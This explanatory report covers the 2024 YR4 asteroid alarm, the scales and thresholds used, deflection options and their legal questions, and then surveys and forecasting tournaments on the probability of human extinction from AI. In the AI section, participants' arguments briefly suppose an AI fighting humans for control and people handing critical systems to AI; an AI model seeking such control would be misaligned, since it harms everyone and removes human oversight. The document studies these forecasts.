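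Astronomers can also simulate future observations to forecast how the probability might change. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, presented such a forecast to IAWN members on 4 February, two weeks before the probability peaked. It would likely fall below 0.1%, but in the worst case it could exceed 20%. It might also still be substantial when the asteroid faded from view in the spring, in which case governments would have had to decide whether to prepare for an impact before they could get new data in 2028.

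### How reliable the figures were

The accuracy of an impact probability depends on the assumptions made about errors in the observations. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, warned that such probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though they were generally much closer. The methods have improved since then, but the three monitoring groups still disagreed about 2024 YR4. In the third week of January, NASA estimated the probability at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. The groups had weighted the observations differently, and had made different choices about which to discard and how to allow for timing errors.

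Specialists from the groups met on 22 and 23 January to compare their work. They accepted that minor differences would remain, but agreed that they should all cross 1% at the same time. On 27 January they did, with estimates of 1.2%, 1.1% and 1.4%. This saved the public from conflicting announcements. But because the groups had discussed which data to trust, their later agreement is weaker evidence that the figures were right. Better evidence comes from Japan's space agency, which used its own software and obtained similar, slightly lower results throughout.

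The Webb observations of 2026 provided another check on the astronomers' error estimates. At the end of the 2025 observations, the best estimate was that the asteroid would pass 269,000 kilometres from the Earth, measured along the strip, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. The new data moved the estimate to 280,610 kilometres and cut the standard error to 720 kilometres. The shift of about 11,600 kilometres was about half of the earlier standard error, so the astronomers had not overstated their precision.

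Nobody can check the 3.1% itself in this way. That would require many asteroids whose impact probability had reached about 3%, to see whether roughly one in 33 of them hit the Earth. So far only two asteroids, Apophis and 2024 YR4, have reached about 3%. The main reason to trust the calculation is that gravity controls an asteroid's path almost completely, so a better measurement now gives a better prediction for 2032. This is not true of most other catastrophes.

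### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use the Torino scale to describe possible impacts to the public. According to the Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, it runs from 0 (no chance of an impact) to 10 (a certain impact that is likely to devastate the whole planet). The level depends on the probability and energy of the impact. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year. Level 3, which 2024 YR4 reached in January 2025, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. An asteroid at this level merits the attention of the public and officials if the possible collision is less than ten years away. CNN (2025) reported that Apophis, which is much larger but had a slightly lower impact probability, had reached level 4.

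Chesley and colleagues thought the scale suited the public but was too crude for specialists. It does not account for the time left before impact, and two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The second problem arose with the first estimates for 2024 YR4. The three groups' estimates were within 20% of one another, but ESA and NEODyS rated the asteroid at level 1 while NASA rated it at level 0. The asteroid later went straight from level 1 to level 3 because neighbouring regions of the scale do not always have consecutive numbers.

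For their own use, specialists have the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues introduced. It compares a possible impact with the background risk, the chance that any object of at least the same energy will hit the Earth before the date in question:

PS = log10(P / (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here P is the impact probability, T the number of years until the possible impact, E its energy in megatons of TNT, and f the expected number of impacts on Earth per year with at least that energy. A score of 0 means that the possible impact is as likely as the background risk. Because the scale is logarithmic, −2 means 1% as likely and +2 means 100 times as likely.

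At the peak, P was 0.031 and T was 7.8 years. An asteroid of typical density that was 56 metres across, one of the estimates at the time, would release about 8 megatons at the expected speed of 17 kilometres a second. The formula then gives f as 0.0057 a year, or one impact every 176 years. Multiplying by 7.8 years gives a background risk of about 0.044. Dividing 0.031 by 0.044 gives 0.70, and the logarithm of that, the asteroid's score, is about −0.16. The chance that this asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 was therefore about 70% of the background risk of an impact of at least that energy before then. In 2002 Chesley and colleagues had not yet seen a score above 0, and thought that anything above −2 deserved moderate public interest.

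That score probably understates how unusual 2024 YR4 was. The formula for f comes from an estimate that Chapman and Morrison made in 1994, and newer estimates of how often asteroids of this size hit are much lower. Farnocchia gives an average of about 5,000 years between impacts, and ESA (2025) says every few thousand years. At one impact every 5,000 years, the Palermo score would be about +1.3, which means that an impact by 2024 YR4 was 20 times as likely as a background impact. Keeping the formula fixed makes scores from different years comparable, but −0.16 is probably not an accurate comparison with the true background.

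Farnocchia also used the 5,000-year figure to estimate how often such alarms should happen. If one asteroid of this size hits Earth every 5,000 years, and one in 100 that reach a 1% probability hits, then an asteroid should reach 1% about every 50 years. This assumes astronomers discover the asteroids in time to raise an alarm, which they often do not for objects this small.

### What a 1% probability triggered

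IAWN has to issue a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* describes the rule as covering impacts within the next 20 years, while *The Impact Hazard Assessment* gives 50 years. The possible impact in 2032 was well within both limits.

NASA has its own rule for notifying the US government. On the evening of 28 January its acting planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, sent notices to the agency's leaders, the White House science office, the State Department, the Space Force and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The covering email said "This is not an exercise" because these offices had received similar messages in drills.

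The next day IAWN issued its first formal warning about a real asteroid. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability of impact at 1.3% and listed the regions the asteroid could hit, including northern South America and Africa. IAWN sent the warning to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a body of space agencies that considers missions to deflect asteroids, and to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passed it on to member states.

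The advisory group's own threshold for planning missions is a chance above 1% of an impact within 50 years by an object larger than 50 metres. 2024 YR4 met all three conditions according to estimates at the time, but the threshold is only guidance. On 5 February the group decided that it was too early to recommend anything and agreed to look again when the asteroid faded from view in late April or early May. By then the observations would be complete, and planning could still start with little loss of time. The group did not have to revisit the question, because the probability fell sharply two weeks later.

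The warning also made it easier to get telescope time. IAWN coordinated the large observatories so that two or three of them covered each period, enough to expose an error at any one site without unnecessary duplication. The request for Webb had started in mid-January, when a former astronaut, Rusty Schweickart, alerted the astronomer Andrew Rivkin to the asteroid. Rivkin then asked Fast, who encouraged the idea, about using the telescope. The telescope's managers approved the observations while an Earth impact was still possible, and kept them in the schedule afterwards as a test. Webb's observations in March 2025 narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's diameter from 40–90 metres to 60 ± 7 metres.

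So crossing the 1% threshold mainly led to messages and measurements. Because these cost little compared with the damage from an impact, it was reasonable to act on a 1% probability, even though 99 in 100 such alarms would be false.

### Lessons from NASA's review

Borzych finds that radar might have prevented the alarm. Radar measures an asteroid's distance directly and is far more precise than an optical image, but it works only while the object is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have detected 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but nobody knew then that the asteroid was important, and the three people who operate the radar were away for the holidays. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, had it not collapsed in 2020, could have observed the asteroid until about 2 January. Within a week, Arecibo alone could have matched the precision that optical telescopes and Webb took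 until May to reach. Borzych reports that it would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid below level 3.

Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of also learned about 2024 YR4's rating too late to observe it with NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii, which could have done so until 2 January. In April 2025, IAWN tested automatic alerts and a shared messaging channel on 2025 FA22, an asteroid about a hundred metres across. *2024 YR4* (2026) gives an initial impact probability of 0.012% for 2025 FA22. New observations later ruled out an impact.

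About a fifth of the data arrived in an old format with no place for error estimates, and a few observatories still used outdated star catalogues, so the analysts gave their measurements less weight or left them out. The calculations depended on very few people. When wildfires closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January and shut down its servers, Farnocchia kept working on the asteroid from Idaho, while the groups in Europe continued their own calculations. NASA will need more automation and probably more staff. New telescopes should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects, and specialists' forecasts of additional level 1 cases range from several a year to one a month.

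Borzych considers the public communication generally a success. NASA and ESA coordinated their statements, and ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of an impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Most news reports gave the facts without sensationalism, but one newspaper redrew an amateur scientist's fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might land and added several countries that were not on the original. Smaller papers then copied the mistake.

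Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. Many headlines only announced each increase, such as "NASA doubles chance of asteroid hitting Earth," which the review lists from the *Express*. A reader who saw only these could easily have thought that the asteroid was getting closer to hitting us, or that NASA kept correcting its mistakes. Borzych thinks that consistent explanations helped the media understand, but the evidence is press coverage and the recollections of specialists. The review includes no survey of the public, so it cannot show how many people understood the rise, or whether the sudden fall made them less likely to believe the next warning.

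NASA could probably have explained the rise better. When the probability reached 2.3%, NASA correctly told readers that further observations might rule out an impact or raise the figure again, but it did not tell them that a rise is common even for an asteroid that is going to miss. They needed a forecast like the one Farnocchia gave on 4 February, that the probability would most likely disappear but could go a good deal higher first. If an agency published such a forecast with its first warning, people could interpret the next increase before they read about it in a headline.

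## Deciding whether to deflect an asteroid

To decide whether to launch a spacecraft at an asteroid, a government needs an accurate impact probability, but it also needs to know how heavy the asteroid is, how long a mission would take to build and who would suffer if it went wrong. If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had still been a threat when it faded from view in spring 2025, telescopes on the ground could not have checked it again until 2028, four years before the possible impact. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads the planetary defence programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that waiting that long would not have been an option. Patrick Michel, the lead scientist of ESA's Hera asteroid mission, thought that a mission to stop the asteroid was possible but would have left no room for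 error.

### Why a mission has to start early

The simplest way to deflect an asteroid is to hit it with a fast spacecraft, called a kinetic impactor. The collision changes the asteroid's speed slightly, and over several years this moves it thousands of kilometres from where it would have been. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated what it would take to deflect 2024 YR4, which then had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In the worst case, a kinetic impactor would have to shift it by 2,600 kilometres. A change in speed of 0.22 centimetres per second would be enough in November 2028, when the asteroid would next be closest to the Sun. Fifty days before the possible Moon impact, it would take 310 centimetres per second, about 1,400 times as much.

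Pushing an asteroid too hard could break it into large pieces that are still on a collision course. Engineers therefore try to keep the change in its velocity below a tenth of its escape velocity, the speed at which a loose rock would escape the asteroid's gravity. At 2024 YR4's median estimated mass, the limit was about 0.34 centimetres per second. After early March 2029, fully deflecting the asteroid would have required a larger change than that.

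NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) gives the usual development time as three years for a spacecraft that flies past an asteroid and five for one that stays alongside it. Engineers would have had to start work on the second kind in late 2023, a year before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, to have it ready by late 2028.

The effect of an impactor also depends on the asteroid's mass:

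change in speed = β × m × v / M

Here m is the mass of the spacecraft, v its speed relative to the asteroid and M the asteroid's mass. The factor β accounts for debris thrown back out of the crater, which adds to the push. Even after the Webb telescope had measured the asteroid's diameter, estimates of M ran from about 51,000 to 711,000 tonnes. An impactor that would change the asteroid's speed by the required 0.22 centimetres per second at the median mass would change it by about 1.1 at the lowest mass, six times the safe limit for that mass. At the highest mass, the change would be less than 0.08, about a third of what was needed. Astronomers could therefore have been certain that the asteroid would hit without knowing how hard to push it.

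### What DART showed

A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's orbit by hitting it at high speed. NASA has tested this method once, in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 32 minutes, according to *Защо 14 години не са достатъчни*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Pogled.info.

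DART did not show how other asteroids, which range from loose piles of rubble to solid rock or iron, would respond. On the basis of DART, Barbee and colleagues assume that the debris doubles the push (β = 2), but they think β could be much higher in a faster collision. A higher value would help a mission to destroy an asteroid but could spoil a gentle deflection. DART also did not test a series of impactors, which a heavy asteroid might require. ESA's Hera mission should fill some of these gaps. According to Johns Hopkins APL, Hera's task is to measure Dimorphos and the effects of the impact in detail.

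### The options for 2024 YR4

While an Earth impact was still possible, doing nothing might have been sensible if the asteroid had turned out to be small and headed for the open ocean. If it had been headed for a populated area, governments could have evacuated people or tried to stop it. Simulations at Livermore suggested that one impactor like DART could deflect a 90-metre asteroid, but the shift would need ten years to build up, and less than eight remained. Specialists therefore also considered disruption, which means breaking the asteroid into pieces too small to do much harm. Scientific American cites research in which a one-megaton nuclear explosion vaporises a 100-metre asteroid.

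*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows and suggested that an impactor like DART could use one of them. But Barbee and colleagues judged deflection impractical in the lunar case, because a launch window is of little use without a finished spacecraft and a good estimate of the asteroid's mass. They thought disruption was feasible, partly because an impact meant to destroy an asteroid cannot fail by being too strong. Their rule of thumb is that disruption requires changing the asteroid's speed by at least ten times its escape velocity. A 12-tonne impactor launched in April 2032 could break up an asteroid 81 metres across, which is larger than nearly every estimate of 2024 YR4's size.

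A one-megaton nuclear explosive would also work. If the asteroid had the highest plausible mass, the device would have to explode within 85 metres of its surface. A spacecraft travelling at 15 kilometres per second crosses that distance in about six thousandths of a second.

The harm to be prevented was fairly small, so it was a good reason to study the asteroid but a poor reason to set off a nuclear explosion. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, estimated that a lunar impact could throw up to 100,000 tonnes of debris into space. There was about a 1% chance that the asteroid would hit a part of the Moon from which more than a tenth of this debris would reach the Earth within days. Satellites might then have been hit by as many meteoroids as they normally are in several years, or even a decade.

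Under one of Barbee and colleagues' plans, NASA would have started building a reconnaissance spacecraft and an impactor in late 2025. Webb observations ruled out the lunar impact in February 2026, so NASA could have cancelled both after a few months' work. If it had waited for ground telescope observations in June 2028, it would have had six months to prepare a reconnaissance flight that needed three years, and less than two years to prepare an April 2030 impactor that needed about four and a half. Only the later launch dates would have remained. Starting early is therefore much cheaper than the full price of a mission suggests, provided that managers are willing to cancel it. The spacecraft might also have another use, since the National Academies had already recommended a practice flight to an asteroid of about this size.

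### When planning starts

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) in 2013, and Spain's space agency became its 20th member in October 2025. SMPAG's threshold for planning a mission is at least a 1% chance that an object 50 metres or larger will hit Earth within 50 years. The asteroid 2024 YR4 met this threshold. If astronomers know only an object's brightness, SMPAG treats an absolute magnitude of 26 as equivalent to 50 metres, which assumes a very dark surface. With the usual albedo of 0.14, such an object would be only about 22 metres across, so the rule errs on the side of planning too often.

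SMPAG recommends preparations on the ground at a higher probability, above 10%, for impacts within 20 years by objects larger than 20 metres. This difference is reasonable because a space mission needs a long lead time, whereas emergency planners can do little until they know roughly where the asteroid will come down.

These limits determine only when planning starts. The group works by consensus and advises governments, which decide for themselves whether to launch a mission. NASA found that some officials believed the group would choose the mission, and that neither the group's guidance nor the American equivalent properly explains how to choose one.

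### The exercise of April 2024

NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had gathered these officials for a two-day exercise in Maryland. About 95 people took part, from US agencies, foreign space agencies and the United Nations. They had to respond to an invented asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on 12 July 2038, a little over 14 years away. It was probably between 100 and 320 metres across, but could have been from 60 to 800. The possible impact points stretched from the South Pacific across North America and the Mediterranean to Saudi Arabia. An impact might affect nobody or as many as 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. Astronomers would not be able to observe the asteroid again for seven months.

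After the first day, a small group drew up three options for senior leaders.

| Option | Rough cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for telescopes in November 2024 | – | Better impact probability and location |
| Start a flyby mission now | $200–400 million | First close look in July 2027 or July 2028 |
| Start a mission to stay alongside the asteroid | $800 million–$1 billion | Precise mass and detailed images |

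For another $200–300 million, engineers could equip the third mission to deflect the asteroid as well.

Participants broadly favoured reconnaissance, and NASA's leaders would have supported both missions. But senior officials predicted that Congress would not pay for a mission until the probability of impact reached 100%. They expected no money even at 72%, although international planning starts at 1%. One participant wrote that "Congress will tell us to wait". Congress is not on the list of participating organisations, so the officials were only guessing.

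If NASA waits seven months, it will spend nothing at first and might learn that the asteroid will miss, but telescopes would reveal little more about the asteroid's size. Waiting would also leave only a year to prepare for the earlier flyby launch, in November 2025, so the first close look would probably slip from 2027 to 2028. If NASA starts at once, there is a 28% chance that it will spend up to $400 million on an asteroid that was going to miss.

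The flyby could easily save more than that. Participants did not know whether deflection would take one impactor or twelve. DART cost about $325 million, so eleven unnecessary impactors at that price would cost nearly $3.6 billion. This makes the flyby easy to justify at a 72% chance of impact. At 1% or 2%, the money would nearly always go on a harmless asteroid, so it makes more sense to pay for design work first and postpone the expensive stages.

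Participants wanted to know when each decision was due and how much money it would commit, which the briefings had left out. A participant from US Space Command proposed that the government first decide how much risk it would accept and then choose missions to match. NASA had always listed the possible missions first and then calculated the remaining risk. Participants also noted that no international body plans for disaster relief after an impact, and that governments would change several times over 14 years. Lindley Johnson, a former head of NASA's planetary defence office, thought the largest gap was that astronomers do not know the whole asteroid population, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024).

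From August 2024 to May 2025, the advisory group ran an exercise of its own on another invented asteroid. Its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) describes weekly meetings and separate teams for reconnaissance, deflection, costs and communication. One lesson was to involve the group's lawyers from the beginning, according to its *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The next exercise is for a conference in Montreal in May 2027. NASA is preparing a scenario with an asteroid about the size of the Tunguska object, according to *Учёные готовятся к повторению Тунгусского события* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site.

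### Who decides and who is liable

Slowing an asteroid down puts it on a slightly shorter orbit, so it reaches the Earth's orbit earlier and the impact point moves along a line across the Earth's surface. A series of impactors, or an ion beam that pushes the asteroid gently for months or years, would move that point gradually. If the mission failed partway, the asteroid could hit a country that had not been in danger before. Kinetic impactors can usually only slow an asteroid, so engineers may not be able to choose which countries the point crosses. A single push strong enough to make the asteroid miss the Earth would avoid this problem, but it may break the asteroid. Participants in the 2024 exercise also suggested that several countries send spacecraft to monitor the deflection. This would give the countries along the line reliable information but no say in the decision.

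Nobody has settled who may authorise a deflection mission. The UN Security Council could approve one, but any permanent member could veto it. Lawyers from NASA and the State Department said that a group of countries could agree among themselves instead. A country could also act alone, or refuse to act. The places that asteroid 2024 YR4 might have hit were in South America, Africa and South Asia, not in the United States, which leads the world in deflection technology. Some specialists told Scientific American they wondered whether the US government would have helped freely, demanded something in return or done nothing.

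Fear of liability could also discourage a country from deflecting an asteroid, even if it is able to. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground. It is much less clear whether this covers damage by an asteroid that the object has pushed. Governments could agree in advance to protect a country from liability if it acts with their consent and fails. The advisory group's lawyers have been preparing a report on liability and on whether states have a duty to act, but the money for their coordinator ran out in August 2024. In October 2025, ten space agencies, including those of China, Japan and Russia, still had no representative among these lawyers.

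### Nuclear explosives

In the 2024 exercise, a single nuclear explosive could have deflected the asteroid even if it was unusually heavy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in outer space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from stationing nuclear weapons there. State Department officials said that the United States takes these obligations seriously and would use a nuclear explosive only as a last resort. The lawyers thought that in an emergency the Security Council or a broad coalition could make using one legitimate. A Defense Department participant suggested revising the Outer Space Treaty, but the State Department objected that countries might never ratify a new version.

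A State Department official wanted to put off discussing the matter as long as possible, while another participant wanted rules in advance. The case for early rules is fairly strong, because delay can leave a nuclear explosive as the only method that would still work. A third participant asked how Americans would feel if a hostile country in the asteroid's path launched a nuclear mission on its own. In October 2025, SMPAG was still collecting literature for its study of the nuclear option, and its report on what happens if a mission fails was still a draft.

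### The misuse objection

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They were wary of building such a system before a real threat required it. Their argument is powerful because large impacts are rare. If a 1-kilometre asteroid hits every 650,000 years on average, the technology could do more harm than good if the yearly chance of an equally destructive misuse were even slightly above 1 in 650,000, and nobody can show that the chance is lower than that.

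The difficulty of steering an asteroid into the Earth partly answers the concern that deflection technology could be misused. A 1-kilometre asteroid has about 5,000 times the volume of 2024 YR4, so an impactor that could deflect 2024 YR4 would barely change the larger asteroid's path. Smaller asteroids are also hard to aim. Based on Barbee and colleagues' figures, redirecting 2024 YR4 from a collision with the Moon to one with the Earth would have required changing its velocity by about 21 centimetres per second in November 2028, some 60 times the limit for deflecting it without risking breaking it apart.

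An asteroid could also be directed at the Earth indirectly, through a keyhole, a small region near the Earth where gravity bends a passing asteroid's path so that it returns and hits years later. Barbee and colleagues list one, leading to an Earth impact in 2047, that was only about 3,600 kilometres from the positions in which 2024 YR4 would have hit the Moon. A push of roughly 0.3 centimetres per second in 2028 might have been enough to send the asteroid through it. The researchers consider it extremely unlikely that this would happen by accident. Doing it on purpose would require very precise aim, and other countries would have nearly two decades to notice and push the asteroid away again. A state that could manage this would already have faster and more reliable weapons.

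The objection is therefore weak against telescopes, reconnaissance spacecraft or tests like DART, but stronger against a standing force of nuclear explosives, which could move much larger asteroids. At the 2024 exercise, a State Department official advised against developing a nuclear system in advance because of the risk of proliferation. Planning for such a system without building it is probably the right compromise for now. But if astronomers discovered a large asteroid only a few years before impact, governments might have to rely on a method that nobody had tested in space.

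## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

Researchers have no past cases of human extinction from AI to count and no orbit to calculate, as they do for an asteroid, so they estimate its probability by asking people for their judgement. The most elaborate attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-range forecasts, spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

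### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. The participants were not a random sample of superforecasters or experts. According to figures from the full report, quoted in readers' comments on the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Worry about extinction from AI is common in that movement.

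Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to improve both the forecasts and the written reasons for them. For the AI question, "extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer they came. The method is based on the assumption that careful work brings everyone nearer to the truth, which makes the truth the best guide to other people's answers. Participants who predicted these answers well and also wrote persuasive arguments could earn a bonus.

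The table gives the results for extinction from AI by 2100, as AI as Normal Technology reports them.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts disagreed with one another more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. The experts' median, 3%, was eight times the superforecasters' median, but the experts' upper quartile was 48 times their lower quartile. At least a quarter of the experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster. Quoting only the experts' median leaves out most of this disagreement.

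In the teams' summaries of their arguments, participants with low estimates doubted that AI would become powerful enough this century. They also argued that killing nearly everybody would be hard, since an AI fighting for control would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes. Participants with high estimates expected rapid progress to continue, and thought people would hand critical systems over to AI because it was efficient. The difficulty of killing the last survivors clearly mattered to the superforecasters. Their median estimate for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 2.1%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

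### Why few people changed their minds

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it easier to explain if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

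The format may also have kept some people from changing their minds. Several participants wrote in comments on the institute's announcement that the work was slow and tiring. Team members, most of them anonymous, held their discussions in written threads, and one person recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

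It probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works that had little to do with AI. There were signs of this in the tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics.

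Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is a weak reason to trust the lower numbers, because superforecasters beat the experts at this task only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time talking to each other. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

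### Checking the short-range forecasts

The tournament also included questions that would resolve sooner, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
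|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

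So far, the correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk has been close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe, but they can't yet do so. More questions resolve in 2030, which may help.

The underestimate of AI progress still matters, because part of the superforecasters' case for a low risk was that powerful AI would come late or not at all. In a survey after the tournament, they put only a 13% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, by 2070. When asked to assume that AGI did arrive by then, they raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. AI experts who answered the same survey went from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters had been wrong only about timing, their answers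 suggest that they should have said roughly 1%, which would still have left most of the disagreement.

### Newer surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them, and 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The question had no time limit and included outcomes in which everybody survives, so the 5% isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%.

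People who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey like this. Only 17% of those invited to the 2022 survey responded. In a *FAQ* on its methods (2025), AI Impacts says that it has tried different payments to raise the response rate, and that answers depend on how it frames a question. Self-selection can have a very large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5%.

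Familiarity with the arguments for AI risk may also affect forecasts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field notes that among prominent researchers it ranges from effectively zero for Yann LeCun to 99% for Roman Yampolskiy. A survey of AI safety specialists reaches the people who know the arguments best, but many of them chose that specialty because they found the arguments convincing.

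*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

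These numbers are higher than the tournament's, but "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or some comparable harm to rights or democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the actual probability implied is lower, but the calculation shows how different these estimates are from forecasts of extinction.

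Saeri and colleagues could calculate the response rate for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This kept out uninformed guesses, but it also meant that the people rating each risk had chosen to study it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses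 slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The probabilities by 2030 for the same scenarios were 0.08% and 1%. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The superforecasters on this panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. This fits the tournament, where the two groups disagreed mostly about extreme outcomes.

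| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous capabilities, within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% |
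| AI experts on the panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

The figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Each row in the table has a different definition or date, so the table can't be read as a trend.

The format in which people answer may affect their estimates as much as the definition does. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. In a comment on the announcement, one of the institute's employees thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public. This is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. The tournament's reading material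 on AI listed seven earlier estimates, including Toby Ord's 1 in 10 and four of exactly 5%. Participants had also read about Joe Carlsmith's figure, which came from a chain of premises.

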